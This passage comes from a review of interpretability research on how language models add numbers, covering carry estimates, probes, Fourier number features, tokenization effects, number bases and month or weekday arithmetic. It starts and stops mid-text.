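This is the combined value of all the lower columns, measured in units of the current column. Its whole part is the carry. Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate contains random noise with a standard deviation of σ, and that the model rounds this estimate down. It makes an error when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. If δ is the decimal part of Φ, the chance of an error is:

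P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1−δ)/σ)

Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The first term is the probability that the carry is too small, and the second is the probability that it is too large. With σ = 0.05, errors should be almost impossible at Φ = 1.5, but at Φ = 1.98 the carry should be too large about a third of the time.

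The researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B, which tokenizes numbers digit by digit, asking it for 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers without any working. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit so that earlier mistakes could not cause later ones. Errors were frequent when the carry potential was close to a whole number and rare halfway between, giving a curve shaped like a row of bathtubs. The formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate, with σ at about 0.05.

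Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B produced similar curves. The estimated noise in Qwen3-4B rose to 0.12 when it added four numbers and 0.25 when it added five. The curves include only digits that were wrong by one, but these made up 93% of the errors at the position the researchers studied most closely. The first and last digits of the answer did not follow the pattern.

The sums 555+448 and 555+444 show how the accounts differ. Wen and colleagues tested sums of three or more numbers, so applying their formula and noise level to two is only an illustration. For the carry into the hundreds column, the three accounts give:

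| | 555+448 | 555+444 |
|---|---|---|
| Toy algorithm | "Uncertain" becomes 1 | "Uncertain" becomes 0 |
| One-digit lookahead | Tens sum to 9, so guess | Tens sum to 9, so guess |
| Carry potential | 9/10 + 13/100 = 1.03, rounded down to 1 | 9/10 + 9/100 = 0.99, rounded down to 0 |
| Chance of a wrong carry with σ = 0.05 | 27% | 42% |

The toy algorithm always gets the carry right. The lookahead rule cannot distinguish the two sums. Their carry potentials differ by only 0.04, so noise often hides the difference. For the carry into the thousands, the potentials are even closer, 1.003 and 0.999, and the model would be wrong nearly half the time in both cases.

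A noisy carry potential could also explain why the models in the lookahead study did better than a coin toss. One unit in the neighbouring column changes the potential by 0.1, twice the noise estimated for Qwen3-4B, while one unit in the next column changes it by only 0.01. So the model would usually read the neighbouring column correctly but get only partial information from the one after it.

With σ = 0.05 and random units digits, the formula predicts that when the tens sum to 9, accuracy on the hundreds digit will be 68% if the units carry and 76% if they don't. Gemma 2 2B scored 68% and 75%. The match may be partly luck, since the noise level comes from another model and a harder task, and the same value fits the other two models less well. But a strict one-column lookahead cannot produce a pair of scores like this.

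The bathtub curve alone doesn't show whether a model follows the lookahead rule or relies on a noisy estimate. With three numbers, the lookahead rule leaves the carry uncertain when the next column sums to 8, 9, 18 or 19, which puts the carry potential near 1 or 2. A model following the rule would also make its errors where the carry potential is close to a whole number. Error rates within these uncertain cases can distinguish the two explanations. When two numbers have tens digits that sum to 9, a noisy estimate should go wrong much more often if the units digits sum to 9 or 10 than if they sum to 0 or 18, while the lookahead rule predicts the same error rate for all of them.

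### Graded carries in toy models

The contrast between toy transformers that carry in discrete steps and pretrained models that estimate a continuous quantity may be less simple than these results suggest. Wen and colleagues also examined addition models from Quirke and colleagues, which had never been trained on text. In a partly trained model, the activations for neighbouring answer digits overlapped, much as in Qwen3-4B, and the errors followed the bathtub curve. In a fully trained model, the activations formed separate clusters.

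The graded carry may therefore be an unfinished stage of learning rather than a product of pretraining on general text. Toy transformers are trained on addition until they rarely make errors, but a pretrained model may never reach that point on long sums. The evidence for this is thin because the comparison of clusters relies on two-dimensional maps of the activations, which can mislead. When Wen and colleagues mapped the layers of Qwen3-4B with another version of the same method, a continuous structure appeared as separate pieces.

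Satariyan and colleagues' networks also complicate the contrast. They were trained only on multiplication, yet the ring in their middle layers orders carries from 0 to 30 by size. When the researchers copied activations for one middle column between problems with different carries, the answer digit changed by the corresponding amount in 95 to 100% of cases. By the last layer, the activations were grouped by answer digit and no longer followed the carry.

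Most of these networks' remaining errors are also off by one. Satariyan and colleagues give two possible reasons. The carry could be slightly too high or too low, or the error could come from the digits, which lie on a separate circle where a small change in angle gives a neighbouring digit. The second reason could apply to pretrained models too, since Levy and Geva found digit circles in them, but it would not explain why Qwen3-4B's errors cluster near whole carry potentials.

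Activations that form an ordered ring do not necessarily represent a continuous carry. Satariyan and colleagues compared activations by their whole-number carries. They did not test whether a potential of 12.9 lies closer to 13 than one of 12.1 does, as Wen and colleagues' account requires. With 31 possible carries, placing similar values near each other can be useful even if the network never represents the values in between. In two-number addition the carry is always 0 or 1, so there is much less to order. Whether a carry looks graded may therefore depend on the task and on how long the model has trained, as well as on pretraining.

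### What a readable carry proves

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used probes to follow addition through the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At the last position of the prompt, linear probes for the carries in three-digit sums began to improve at about layer 14 and were almost perfect by layer 19 for carries from the units, tens and hundreds. Probes for the individual digits of the answer became reliable only near layer 28. Yan also converted each layer's activations directly into token predictions, and the right answer first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 31.

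Another of Yan's tests casts doubt on the finding that carries become readable before digits, an order that resembles column addition. In this test, probes could distinguish ten consecutive sums, such as 500 to 509, by layer 19. These sums differ only in their last digit, so the units digit must have been readable as early as the carries. The probes for individual digits may have needed a clearer signal because they had ten classes and only 1,000 examples in total, a quarter as many as the probes for consecutive sums.

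Decoding a carry from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model computed one. If the units digits of two numbers are 5 and 8 and the answer ends in 3, the carry is (5+8−3)/10 = 1. A probe could calculate this from the digits of the question and the answer, even if the model reached the answer without carrying. Yan acknowledges that the probes show only correlations and do not prove that the model uses the information they decode.

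Wen and colleagues used probes to correct Qwen3-4B's answers. One probe read the last digit of the column's sum and another estimated the carry potential, both from the final layer. The researchers replaced the model's digit if it did not fit the column sum plus any carry within 0.1 of the estimate. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. The method fixed 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged.

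Most of the errors came from the carry rather than from adding the digits within a column. In a version of the test without the 0.1 tolerance, giving the method the true carry raised the share of correct digits to 96.0%, while giving it the true column sum raised the share only to 90.5%.

The correction shows that the final layer contains information that could improve the answer. Wen and colleagues go further and take it as causal evidence that the model keeps the right information and then rounds it wrongly. But the probes were small neural networks trained on the correct values, and they may have combined the information in ways the model does not. A probe trained to read the correct digit did almost as well, at 89.1%, and on Qwen3-8B it did better than the method based on the carry potential. The improvement therefore gives little specific support to the idea that the model represents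 the carry with decimal places.

The researchers also pushed activations in the final layer of Qwen3-4B from the cluster for one carry towards the cluster for the next. In their four examples, the answer changed more easily when the carry potential was close to a whole number. But the two clusters belong to different answer digits, so the push may have changed the output directly. Satariyan and colleagues treat interventions at the last layer only as a check that the method works, since the activation there determines the output. The intervention in Gemma 2 9B partly avoids this problem because it changed a particular group of neurons earlier in the network.

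### Carries in written working

When a model writes out column addition, the carry appears in the text, and later steps can read it from there.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* studies carrying in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a pretrained model that was trained further in three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. The author compared the versions of the model after each stage on sums of two, four and six digits. Probes could read the carry into and out of a column about equally well after the first stage and the last.

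Changing the carry was much harder. The author first pushed activations in the directions the probes had found, but this did not change the carries correctly. Two other methods used pairs of sums in which a different incoming carry should change only one answer digit. One method learned which part of an activation to swap and produced the expected answer in 1 of 64 test pairs after the first stage and 8 of 64 after the last. The other copied the activations of the eight tokens just before the column's calculation and never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts. In the toy transformers of Quirke and colleagues, by contrast, copying a carry changed the right digit and no others.

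The author suggests that the model may spread the carry over many places or represent it in a form these methods miss, or that the interventions targeted the wrong places. Another possible reason is that, if the carry is already written in the working, the model can reread it from earlier tokens even after an intervention changes a few later activations.

To test the effect of the written working, the author blocked the model's attention to particular passages and measured how much its later predictions changed. Passages that applied a carry had more influence after the last two training stages than after the first. Working written by the final version led to more correct answers, whichever version used it. Preference training made the model similarly sensitive to statements about carries without a comparable gain in accuracy, so relying on a written carry did not by itself make the model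 better at addition.

If Qwen3-4B's errors come from rounding a noisy estimate, having it write out its working from right to left should remove most of them. Written carries are whole numbers even if the model's internal estimates are not, so it would need to add only one column and one known carry at a time. Its errors should then no longer cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. Comparing one model's error curves with and without written working would test this.

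## Training experiments that vary pretraining, number format and task

Researchers can test whether training data, size or number format explains the differences between toy and pretrained models by training their own models and changing one of these factors at a time. Most of these experiments examine number embeddings and accuracy rather than whole circuits, so they are better evidence of where periodic number features come from than of how models carry digits.

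### GPT-2 with and without pretraining

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, compared a pretrained GPT-2-XL (48 layers, about 1.5 billion parameters) with an identical network that started from random weights. They trained both on sums of two numbers from 0 to 260, worded in ways such as "Put together 15 and 93". The pretrained model answered 99.74% of new sums correctly after 50 passes through the training data, while the other network answered 94.44% correctly after 500 passes.

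The fine-tuned model approaches the answer gradually. Answers decoded from its intermediate activations at layers 20 to 30 were rarely exact but often within 10 of the right number.

They then measured how much each attention and MLP module adds to the score of every possible answer, and broke these contributions down into waves. The low-frequency waves, with periods of up to 520, raise the scores of all numbers of roughly the right size. The strongest high-frequency waves have periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15+93=108, the wave of period 2 raises all even numbers, the wave of period 5 raises numbers such as 103, 108 and 113, and the wave of period 10 raises numbers such as 98, 108 and 118. All three waves raise this last group, and the low-frequency waves favour 108 within it.

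To test whether the model needs these waves, the researchers removed either the long ones or the short ones, with the dividing line at a period of about 10. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 99.7% to the following values:

| | Removed from attention | Removed from MLPs | Removed from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short waves | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs therefore supply most of the information about size, while attention supplies much of the information about the last digit. Consistent with this, removing long waves from the MLPs produced answers that were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, while removing short waves from attention produced errors of less than 6.

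Kantamneni and Tegmark, by contrast, report that in GPT-J attention copies the two numbers and the MLPs combine them. The two findings may be compatible, because Zhou and colleagues measured only what each module adds directly to the answer scores. An attention head could contribute the last digit by copying it from an earlier position where an MLP had already computed it.

The network trained from scratch had no short-period peaks in its number embeddings or in its modules' contributions to the logits. The layer-40 MLP determined its answers almost alone. All the network's answers were within 2 of the correct sum, so it seems to have learned to estimate the total very accurately without computing the last digit separately.

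Zhou and colleagues then tested whether pretrained token embeddings alone could make up for the missing pretraining. GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) got 53.95% of new sums right when trained from scratch. When they gave it the pretrained token embeddings, kept these fixed and trained everything else from random weights, it got 100% right in each of five runs. They concluded that pretraining is crucial to the mechanism, and that it helps largely by providing number embeddings with Fourier features.

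The experiment shows that the embeddings matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their periodic part. Pretrained embeddings also group numbers by size, which should help with addition too. Removing only the short-period waves from the embeddings and retraining the network would have helped separate the two. The pretrained embeddings also stayed fixed during training, so a network with fixed random embeddings would have been a useful control.

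The study also supports the idea that pretrained models find an answer's size and last digit separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. If they do, their errors should be multiples of 10. With four worked examples in the prompt, 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were 73% of those of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. So were all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations the researchers could not examine. A mistaken carry into the tens would also produce an error of 10, so these figures don't rule out column addition. But the pretrained models' errors differ sharply from those of the network trained from scratch, which were small.

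### When a Fourier peak is misleading

Fu and colleagues, including all four people who wrote the GPT-2 study, later investigated what produces the periodic features. They trained several kinds of network, most with about 300 million parameters, on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They used the Llama 3 tokenizer, so each number from 0 to 999 had its own embedding.

All the networks developed Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The same peaks appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. The counts probably have these peaks because people write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than 47 or 103, so the counts rise every 5 or 10 numbers. An embedding that reflected only how common each number is would have these peaks too, although it would be useless for finding a number's last digit.

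A small example shows how a strong peak can fail to separate numbers. Suppose that each number from 0 to 999 has an embedding with only one dimension, equal to its last digit plus some random noise:

e(n) = (n mod 10) + noise

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the numbers ending in 7 lie close to 7 and those ending in 8 close to 8, so a linear probe can separate them almost perfectly. If the standard deviation is 5, a number ending in 7 could lie almost anywhere between −3 and 17, and the best linear probe finds the right last digit only about 17% of the time. But the average of all 100 numbers ending in 7 is still close to 7. The Fourier peak depends on these averages, so it is about as high as before, and its power is still around 100 times that of the noise at a typical frequency.

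Fu and colleagues used a similar example, without random noise, to prove that a peak is not sufficient. They kept the power at period 10 constant while rearranging 1,000 numbers on a line so that no linear probe could find the last digit more than 10.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

One of the trained networks was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. It had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but a probe could not read the last digit from its embeddings any better than chance. The embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied too much in the directions that should have distinguished one digit from another.

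Zhou and colleagues also removed waves from GPT-2-XL and measured the effect on accuracy, which is stronger evidence than a peak alone. But their filter removed every wave with a period below about 10, so this test doesn't show how much the model needs the peaks at 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in particular.

### What models learn about numbers from text

To compare how well probes read different remainders, Fu and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for guessing. For a remainder on division by T, guessing succeeds one time in T, and kappa is:

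κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Kappa, as a percentage, is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. For T = 10, a probe that gets the last digit right 55% of the time has a kappa of (0.55 − 0.1)/0.9, or 50%.

The researchers trained the same transformer several times, each time removing a different kind of information about numbers. In one version, they replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from other texts. This kept realistic sequences of numbers but broke their connection with the surrounding words. In another, they left the text unchanged but divided it into segments that each contained at most one number, and blocked attention between segments. They also limited how many tokens of context the model could use. In the most drastic version, they replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequency of each.

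The results for the last digit were:

| Training condition | Kappa | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 | 87% |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 | 79% |
| 64 tokens of context | 72.0 | 75% |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 | 58% |
| Eight tokens of context | 51.7 | 57% |
| One number per segment | 45.0 | 51% |
| Two tokens of context | 40.6 | 47% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 | 36% |
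| Numbers drawn at random | Near 0 | About 10% |

The Fourier peaks were nearly the same in every condition, including the last, so number frequencies alone can produce them. However, separating numbers by their last digit requires information about how people use numbers.

The model can learn some of this without seeing worked sums. When each segment contained only one number, the model could never relate two numbers in the same sum, yet the probe still found the last digit about half the time. Even with two tokens of context, where each token has access only to the one before it, kappa was 40.6. Ordinary word patterns could provide some of the clues, such as "st" following 21, 31 and 41, and "nd" following 22, 32 and 42.

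Other numbers nearby also help, since kappa rises from 45.0 with one number per segment to 77.2 with eight. But the experiments don't establish how much the words and the other numbers each contribute. Allowing only one number per segment also shortens the text available to the model, and the context experiments show that shorter text reduces kappa by itself. Swapping numbers between texts adds misleading associations as well as removing useful ones.

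The periods reflect decimal notation. In the model trained on the original text, kappa was 96.1 for remainders on division by 2 and 63.5 for division by 5, but close to zero for division by 3, 7 or 9. A number's last digit determines its remainder on division by 2 or 5, but not on division by 3, 7 or 9.

The type of network and the training method also matter. Fu and colleagues compared two optimizers (procedures that adjust a network's weights during training), Muon and the more common AdamW. The transformer's kappa for the last digit was 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with AdamW. Two newer recurrent architectures, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored between 69.7 and 80.1. Muon worked better for Gated DeltaNet, but AdamW worked better for Mamba-2.

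Adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input directly on to the next layer, raised the LSTM's kappa for the last digit from chance to 39, so recurrence alone does not explain its earlier failure. Transformers have these connections by design, in the form of the residual stream. Learning therefore depends on how well the network can use the information in the text, as well as on the information itself.

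During training on text, the Fourier peaks and the probe scores both rose smoothly, with no sudden transition like the grokking of toy networks trained on modular addition. The gradual rise fits the slow build-up of heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues observed in Pythia.

The quality of the embeddings may affect how easily a model learns to add. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their models on six- and nine-digit addition, the one pretrained on the original text learned much faster than the one pretrained on random numbers. But the second model had also learned that numbers are unrelated to the surrounding text. This could have slowed its learning, as could the lack of last-digit information in its embeddings.

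### Periodic features without any text

Transformers can learn decimal number features from text, and Fu and colleagues found that training on addition alone can also produce them. They trained 300-million-parameter transformers from random weights. Some learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into up to three tokens. Others learned sums of at most 999, so each number and the answer fit in a single token. The researchers trained two models with each optimizer in each condition.

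All four models trained on longer numbers developed clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and probes could read the matching remainders almost perfectly. These models learned the same features from addition alone that other models learn from text.

For the models trained on single-token sums, probes for all the tested remainders stayed near chance, and the peaks in the models' embeddings varied with the optimizer and the random seed. One of the two models trained with AdamW memorised its training examples and later generalised suddenly, while the other never generalised. With Muon, the embeddings had peaks at periods unrelated to the decimal system. The subtraction network described earlier, which also had one token per number, had such periods too.

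The difference comes from how sums carry across token boundaries. When the three-digit groups line up, each answer token is the sum of the matching groups plus any carry, modulo 1000. For example, 111,250+111,200=222,450 and 111,700+111,750=223,450. The last groups total 450 in the first sum and 1450 in the second, but the last token of both answers is 450. The model must therefore produce the same last token for totals that differ by 1000.

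Waves with certain periods do this automatically. If T divides 1000, a wave of period T has the same value at 450 and 1450 because it completes a whole number of cycles between them. Periods 2, 5 and 10 meet this condition, but 3 and 7 do not. These networks also used the same embeddings to read numbers and to score answers, so training them to produce the right output token directly affected the number embeddings.

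In the single-token task, no total exceeds 999, so each total has its own answer and the model doesn't need to treat 450 and 1450 as equivalent. Fu and colleagues point out that the training examples would be the same if the sums wrapped around at 1111 instead of 1000, so the task doesn't favour periods related to 10. A model could place the numbers along a line, use waves with arbitrary periods, or memorise many of the sums.

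The same reasoning applies to single-digit tokens, with 10 in place of 1000, and gives the rule for answer digits in the toy transformers of Quirke and colleagues. When numbers are split into tokens, the model must do modular arithmetic within each token, whether a token holds one digit or three.

The argument explains why periods of 2, 5 and 10 are suitable, but not why the models rely on them more than on other periods that divide 1000, such as 8 or 125. Part of the reason may be that Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so it splits 12,345 into 123 and 45. When two five-digit numbers have a five-digit total, the last answer token wraps around at 100. When two four-digit numbers have a four-digit total, it wraps around at 10. The training data included numbers of every length from one to nine digits, so the models often had to work modulo 10 and 100 as well as 1000.

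The single-token and multi-token tasks differed in more than tokenization. Only about 500,000 sums have a total below 1,000, and the single-token models were trained on each one around 1,000 times, which encourages memorisation. A second experiment removed part of this difference by using six-digit addition in both conditions. One tokenizer split the numbers into groups of three digits, and the other gave most numbers a single token. Only the model with split numbers learned the decimal features.

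This is better evidence that tokenization matters, but the model might have failed because it had too few examples of each number. A tokenizer with a separate token for each six-digit number needs hundreds of thousands of tokens, and each one appears rarely in training. Training a single-token model on sums that wrap around at 1000 would be a useful further test. It would need only 1,000 number tokens, and any decimal features would have to come from the wrap-around, not from splitting numbers.

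### Addition in other number bases

If the task determines the periods, changing the number base should change them. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. Probes perfectly recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the Fourier peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance.

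The researchers explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. Because 10 is 2×5, a model can find the remainder after dividing by 10 by combining the remainders after dividing by 2 and by 5. The same method works for 15, which is 3×5. But 16 is 2×2×2×2 and can't be written as a product of smaller numbers that share no common factor, so the task doesn't split into independent parts.

The results for bases 10 and 15 show clearly that the periods follow the number system. The explanation for base 16 is less convincing. Answers in base 16 also wrap around, so periods such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 should be useful if the argument about token boundaries is right. A network also doesn't need a modulus with separate factors to learn periodic features, since the toy networks learned them for addition modulo 113, at frequencies that varied with their starting weights. The base-16 model may have used waves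 at frequencies that the probes were not designed to detect, but the researchers did not examine how it calculates.

Addition in another base is a different problem for a pretrained model, because the model has already learned decimal addition. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave 32 examples of two-digit addition in base 8 to Gemma 2 9B and asked it to continue. In base 8, a column carries when its digits total 8 or more, so 13+35 is 50 instead of 48.

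Gemma seemed to add in base 10 first and then sometimes adjust the result. When both digits needed adjusting, as in 13+35, it adjusted both in only 16 of 100 sums. When only the units digit needed adjusting, it did so correctly in 14 of 100. It also changed the answer in 7 of 100 sums where the decimal answer was already right. A model trained from scratch in base 15 can develop features suited to that base, but a few examples in a prompt do not give a pretrained model a new way to carry.

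### Another look at GPT-2 trained from scratch

The experiments on addition alone suggest a different reading of the GPT-2 study. Zhou and colleagues used numbers up to 260 so that no total would exceed 520, the largest number their analysis could represent as a single GPT-2 token. Because both numbers and the answer were always single tokens, the network trained from scratch had no token boundaries that would require decimal features, in addition to having no text from which to learn them.

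| Model | Training | Tokens per number | Clear decimal periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, pretrained | Text, then addition | One | Yes |
| GPT-2-XL, from scratch | Addition only | One | No |
| 300-million-parameter model | Addition only | One | No |
| 300-million-parameter model | Addition only | One to three | Yes |

The first two rows support a limited version of the original conclusion. With single-token numbers, GPT-2-XL had the features when it was pretrained but not when it was trained from scratch. However, the last row shows that a transformer can develop them without pretraining, so the absence of text alone doesn't explain why GPT-2-XL didn't develop them when trained from scratch. More likely, neither the training data nor the number format encouraged them.

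This conclusion is an inference from two separate studies, and neither paper draws it. The models differ in size and architecture, and GPT-2 had only 27,400 training examples, compared with about 500,000 possible sums in the later single-token experiment. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train GPT-2-XL from scratch on long sums whose numbers span several tokens. If it developed peaks at 2, 5 and 10 along with readable remainders, the tokens would explain much of the earlier failure. If it didn't, the cause would more likely be something specific to GPT-2 or its training.

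Periodic decimal features do not distinguish toy models from pretrained ones, because training on either text or multi-token addition can produce them. Their absence from a toy model with single-token numbers doesn't show that toy models in general lack them. These experiments also mostly compared embeddings, so two models that both have the features may still add in different ways.

### How much size explains

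The GPT-2 experiments suggest that, without pretraining, a larger network can do better than a smaller one. Trained from scratch, GPT-2-small got 53.95% of sums right and GPT-2-XL got 94.44%. But the two runs used different learning rates and numbers of training passes, so size may not explain the whole difference. With pretrained embeddings, GPT-2-small reached 100%, a larger gain than GPT-2-XL showed with twelve times as many parameters.

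Fu and colleagues also tested the embeddings of eight existing language models, from GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). Probes recovered the last digit almost perfectly from all of them, with a kappa of at least 99.4. GPT-2-small scored 99.9, while the researchers' own 300-million-parameter model scored 85.4, so a model does not need to be large to have separable embeddings.

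The most useful comparison is between GPT-2-small and GPT-2-XL, because they share a tokenizer and training text. Their kappas for the last digit are 99.9 and 99.4, and both are at chance for remainders on division by 3 and 7, so size made little difference to these features.

Larger or newer models seem to learn more remainders. Kappa for division by 7 is below 6 in the seven smaller models but 84.4 in DeepSeek-V3. For division by 3, however, Mamba-2.8B scores 99.4 and the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B only 48.5. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so this comparison doesn't show that size causes the differences.

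The researchers extended the test to numbers up to 999,999, probing activations in the middle layers at each number's last token. They consider this a harder test because the last token doesn't determine the whole number. Remainders on division by 2, 5, 10 and 100 were again easy to read from the pretrained models' activations. For the Llama models, though, the last token of a six-digit number contains its last three digits, which are enough to determine all of those remainders. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the models combine information from several tokens.

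None of the experiments described here changes only a model's size and then compares complete addition circuits. Baeumel and colleagues come closer by comparing how Llama 3 8B and 70B handle columns and carries, but they did not train new models. Training transformers of 10 million, 100 million and 300 million parameters on the same long sums with the same tokenizer could test the effect of size directly. If all of them developed a compact carry procedure, size alone would be unlikely to explain the many overlapping mechanisms in pretrained models. If the larger ones developed more redundant or approximate mechanisms, some of the apparent effect of pretraining would come from size.

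### Inferring a changed rule

Pretrained models can also adapt their addition to examples in the prompt. Ye and colleagues tested this with "off-by-one addition", in which every answer is 1 too high. After examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, a model should answer 3+3 with 7. All six models they tested did this at least some of the time, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples.

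When Gemma 2 9B does off-by-one addition, its early layers seem to work out the ordinary sum, and attention heads in later layers add the extra 1. Ablating six of these heads reduced accuracy from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. It had therefore combined its existing addition mechanism with a separate adjustment.

The researchers then tried to reproduce this ability in toy transformers with three layers. Each prompt contained five examples and a new sum, with numbers from 0 to 99. They trained some models only on ordinary addition and others on an equal mixture of ordinary and altered sums. The average accuracies over five runs were:

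| Training data | Ordinary sums | Answers 1 too high | Answers 2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 98.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary and 1 too high | 53.7% | 42.3% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary and 2 too high | 16.0% | 75.7% | 10.6% |

The models trained on a mix of ordinary sums and sums 1 too high did little better than guess which rule applied, even though the five examples in the prompt showed which one it was. Those trained on a mix of ordinary sums and sums 2 too high usually gave the number in between, which was never the correct answer in training. For example, they would tend to answer 3 to 1+1 after training on 2 and 4 as answers.

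This compromise suggests that the toy models gave similar scores to numbers of similar size, so that support for 2 and support for 4 combined to favour 3. The GPT-2 network trained from scratch may have done something similar, since all its errors were also small. But Ye and colleagues did not examine the toy models' circuits.

The comparison doesn't show that general text is necessary for this kind of adaptation, because the pretrained models are far larger as well as more broadly trained. Adding layers to the toy models or changing the proportions of the mixture did not help, but the researchers describe the study as preliminary and suggest that a different training sequence might work. Training toy models on many altered rules, rather than two, would show whether variety in the training tasks is enough.

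### Pretraining on abstract procedures

Pretraining need not involve language or numbers. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained very small, two-layer transformers on data generated by simple rules, such as copying a sequence, removing duplicates or producing balanced brackets. They then trained the same models on tasks that included five-digit addition and ten-digit addition with the digits reversed. The models used digit tokens.

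Different procedures helped with different tasks. Reversed addition benefited from training on Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Addition is similarly local, because each answer digit depends on the digits in its column and a carry from the neighbouring one. The researchers did not test whether this similarity explains the benefit.

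Two shuffling tests ruled out some simpler explanations. The first took the most helpful kind of procedural data for each task and shuffled its sequences, which kept the same symbols but destroyed their order. Pretraining on the shuffled data gave no benefit. The second test shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which greatly reduced the benefit, so pretraining had done more than give the weights helpful magnitudes.

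When Jiang and colleagues moved a model from training on a procedure to training on arithmetic, they gave every token the same starting embedding. The benefit therefore could not have come from number embeddings like those in the GPT-2 study. It had to come from the attention layers or the MLPs. On most tasks, transferring only the attention layers preserved the benefit most consistently, but for reversed addition, transferring the MLPs or the whole model worked better.

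Pretraining can therefore help a model learn addition in at least two ways, by giving it useful representations of numbers or by preparing the layers that process them. Jiang and colleagues hope that procedural data will make language models rely less on heuristics and more on systematic procedures, but their addition experiments measured accuracy, which cannot show which of these a model uses. Repeating the circuit tests of Quirke and colleagues on these models would show whether procedural pretraining changes how they carry digits or only helps them learn the same method sooner.

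## A direct test on months, weekdays and hours

The toy results for modular addition suggest that a pretrained model should add months on a circle of twelve, weekdays on a circle of seven and hours on a circle of 24. To answer "What month is six months after August?", it would start at 240 degrees, the position of August, the eighth month. Adding six months would turn it another 180 degrees to 420, which is the same position as 60 degrees. That is the position of February, so the model would reach the answer without having to represent the number 14.

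### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange days and months in circles. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some groups of similar features formed circles with the days or months in calendar order.

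They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions right, and Mistral 7B got 125 and 31. Neither model could do the same kind of problem when it was written as plain modular addition, such as 5+3 modulo 7. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions right, so having a circle is not enough to do the task.

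Engels and colleagues tested whether Llama and Mistral use the circles by replacing a day's position on the circle with another day's and setting the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The models therefore get the starting day from the circle, but they may not add by rotating around it. The intervention would have the same effect on a model that converts Monday to 1, adds 2 and converts 3 to Wednesday.

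The weekday circle also seems to be seven separate points with nothing meaningful between them. Engels and colleagues had found that Mistral places "very late on Monday" slightly closer to Tuesday, as if the circle tracked time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, saw similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the day about as much. When they moved a day's representation halfway towards its neighbour on the circle, the hour Llama predicted changed by less than two minutes. A move of the same size in a direction linked to early and late times changed it by one to two hours.

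Separate positions are consistent with rotation, since the toy network for addition modulo 113 also uses only 113 positions on each circle. They are equally consistent with a model that looks up a number for each day and adds the numbers.

### Questions that pass December

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested how Llama-3.1-8B does these additions. They combined every starting month, weekday and hour with every offset up to two full cycles, and also gave the model ordinary sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. Llama got 97% of the ordinary sums right. Its accuracy on the other questions was:

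| | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets within one cycle | 82% | 92% | 97% |
| Offsets in the second cycle | 49% | 51% | 45% |
| Total stays within the first cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Total goes past the end of the cycle | 55% | 65% | 61% |

The last two rows split the same questions by whether the total goes past December. "Four months after January" totals 1+4=5 and stays within the year, while "four months after November" totals 11+4=15 and runs into the next. On a circle, both are the same rotation and should be equally easy. Llama's errors suggest that it treats the months as a sequence with a beginning and an end.

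However, the error pattern depends on the prompt or the version of the model. Of the 144 month questions that Engels and colleagues asked, 78 go past December, and Llama 3 8B made only one error across all 144. In the newer study, Llama-3.1-8B got about two thirds of the same 78 combinations right. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model rotates, so Feucht and colleagues examined its internal workings.

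### Where the two inputs meet

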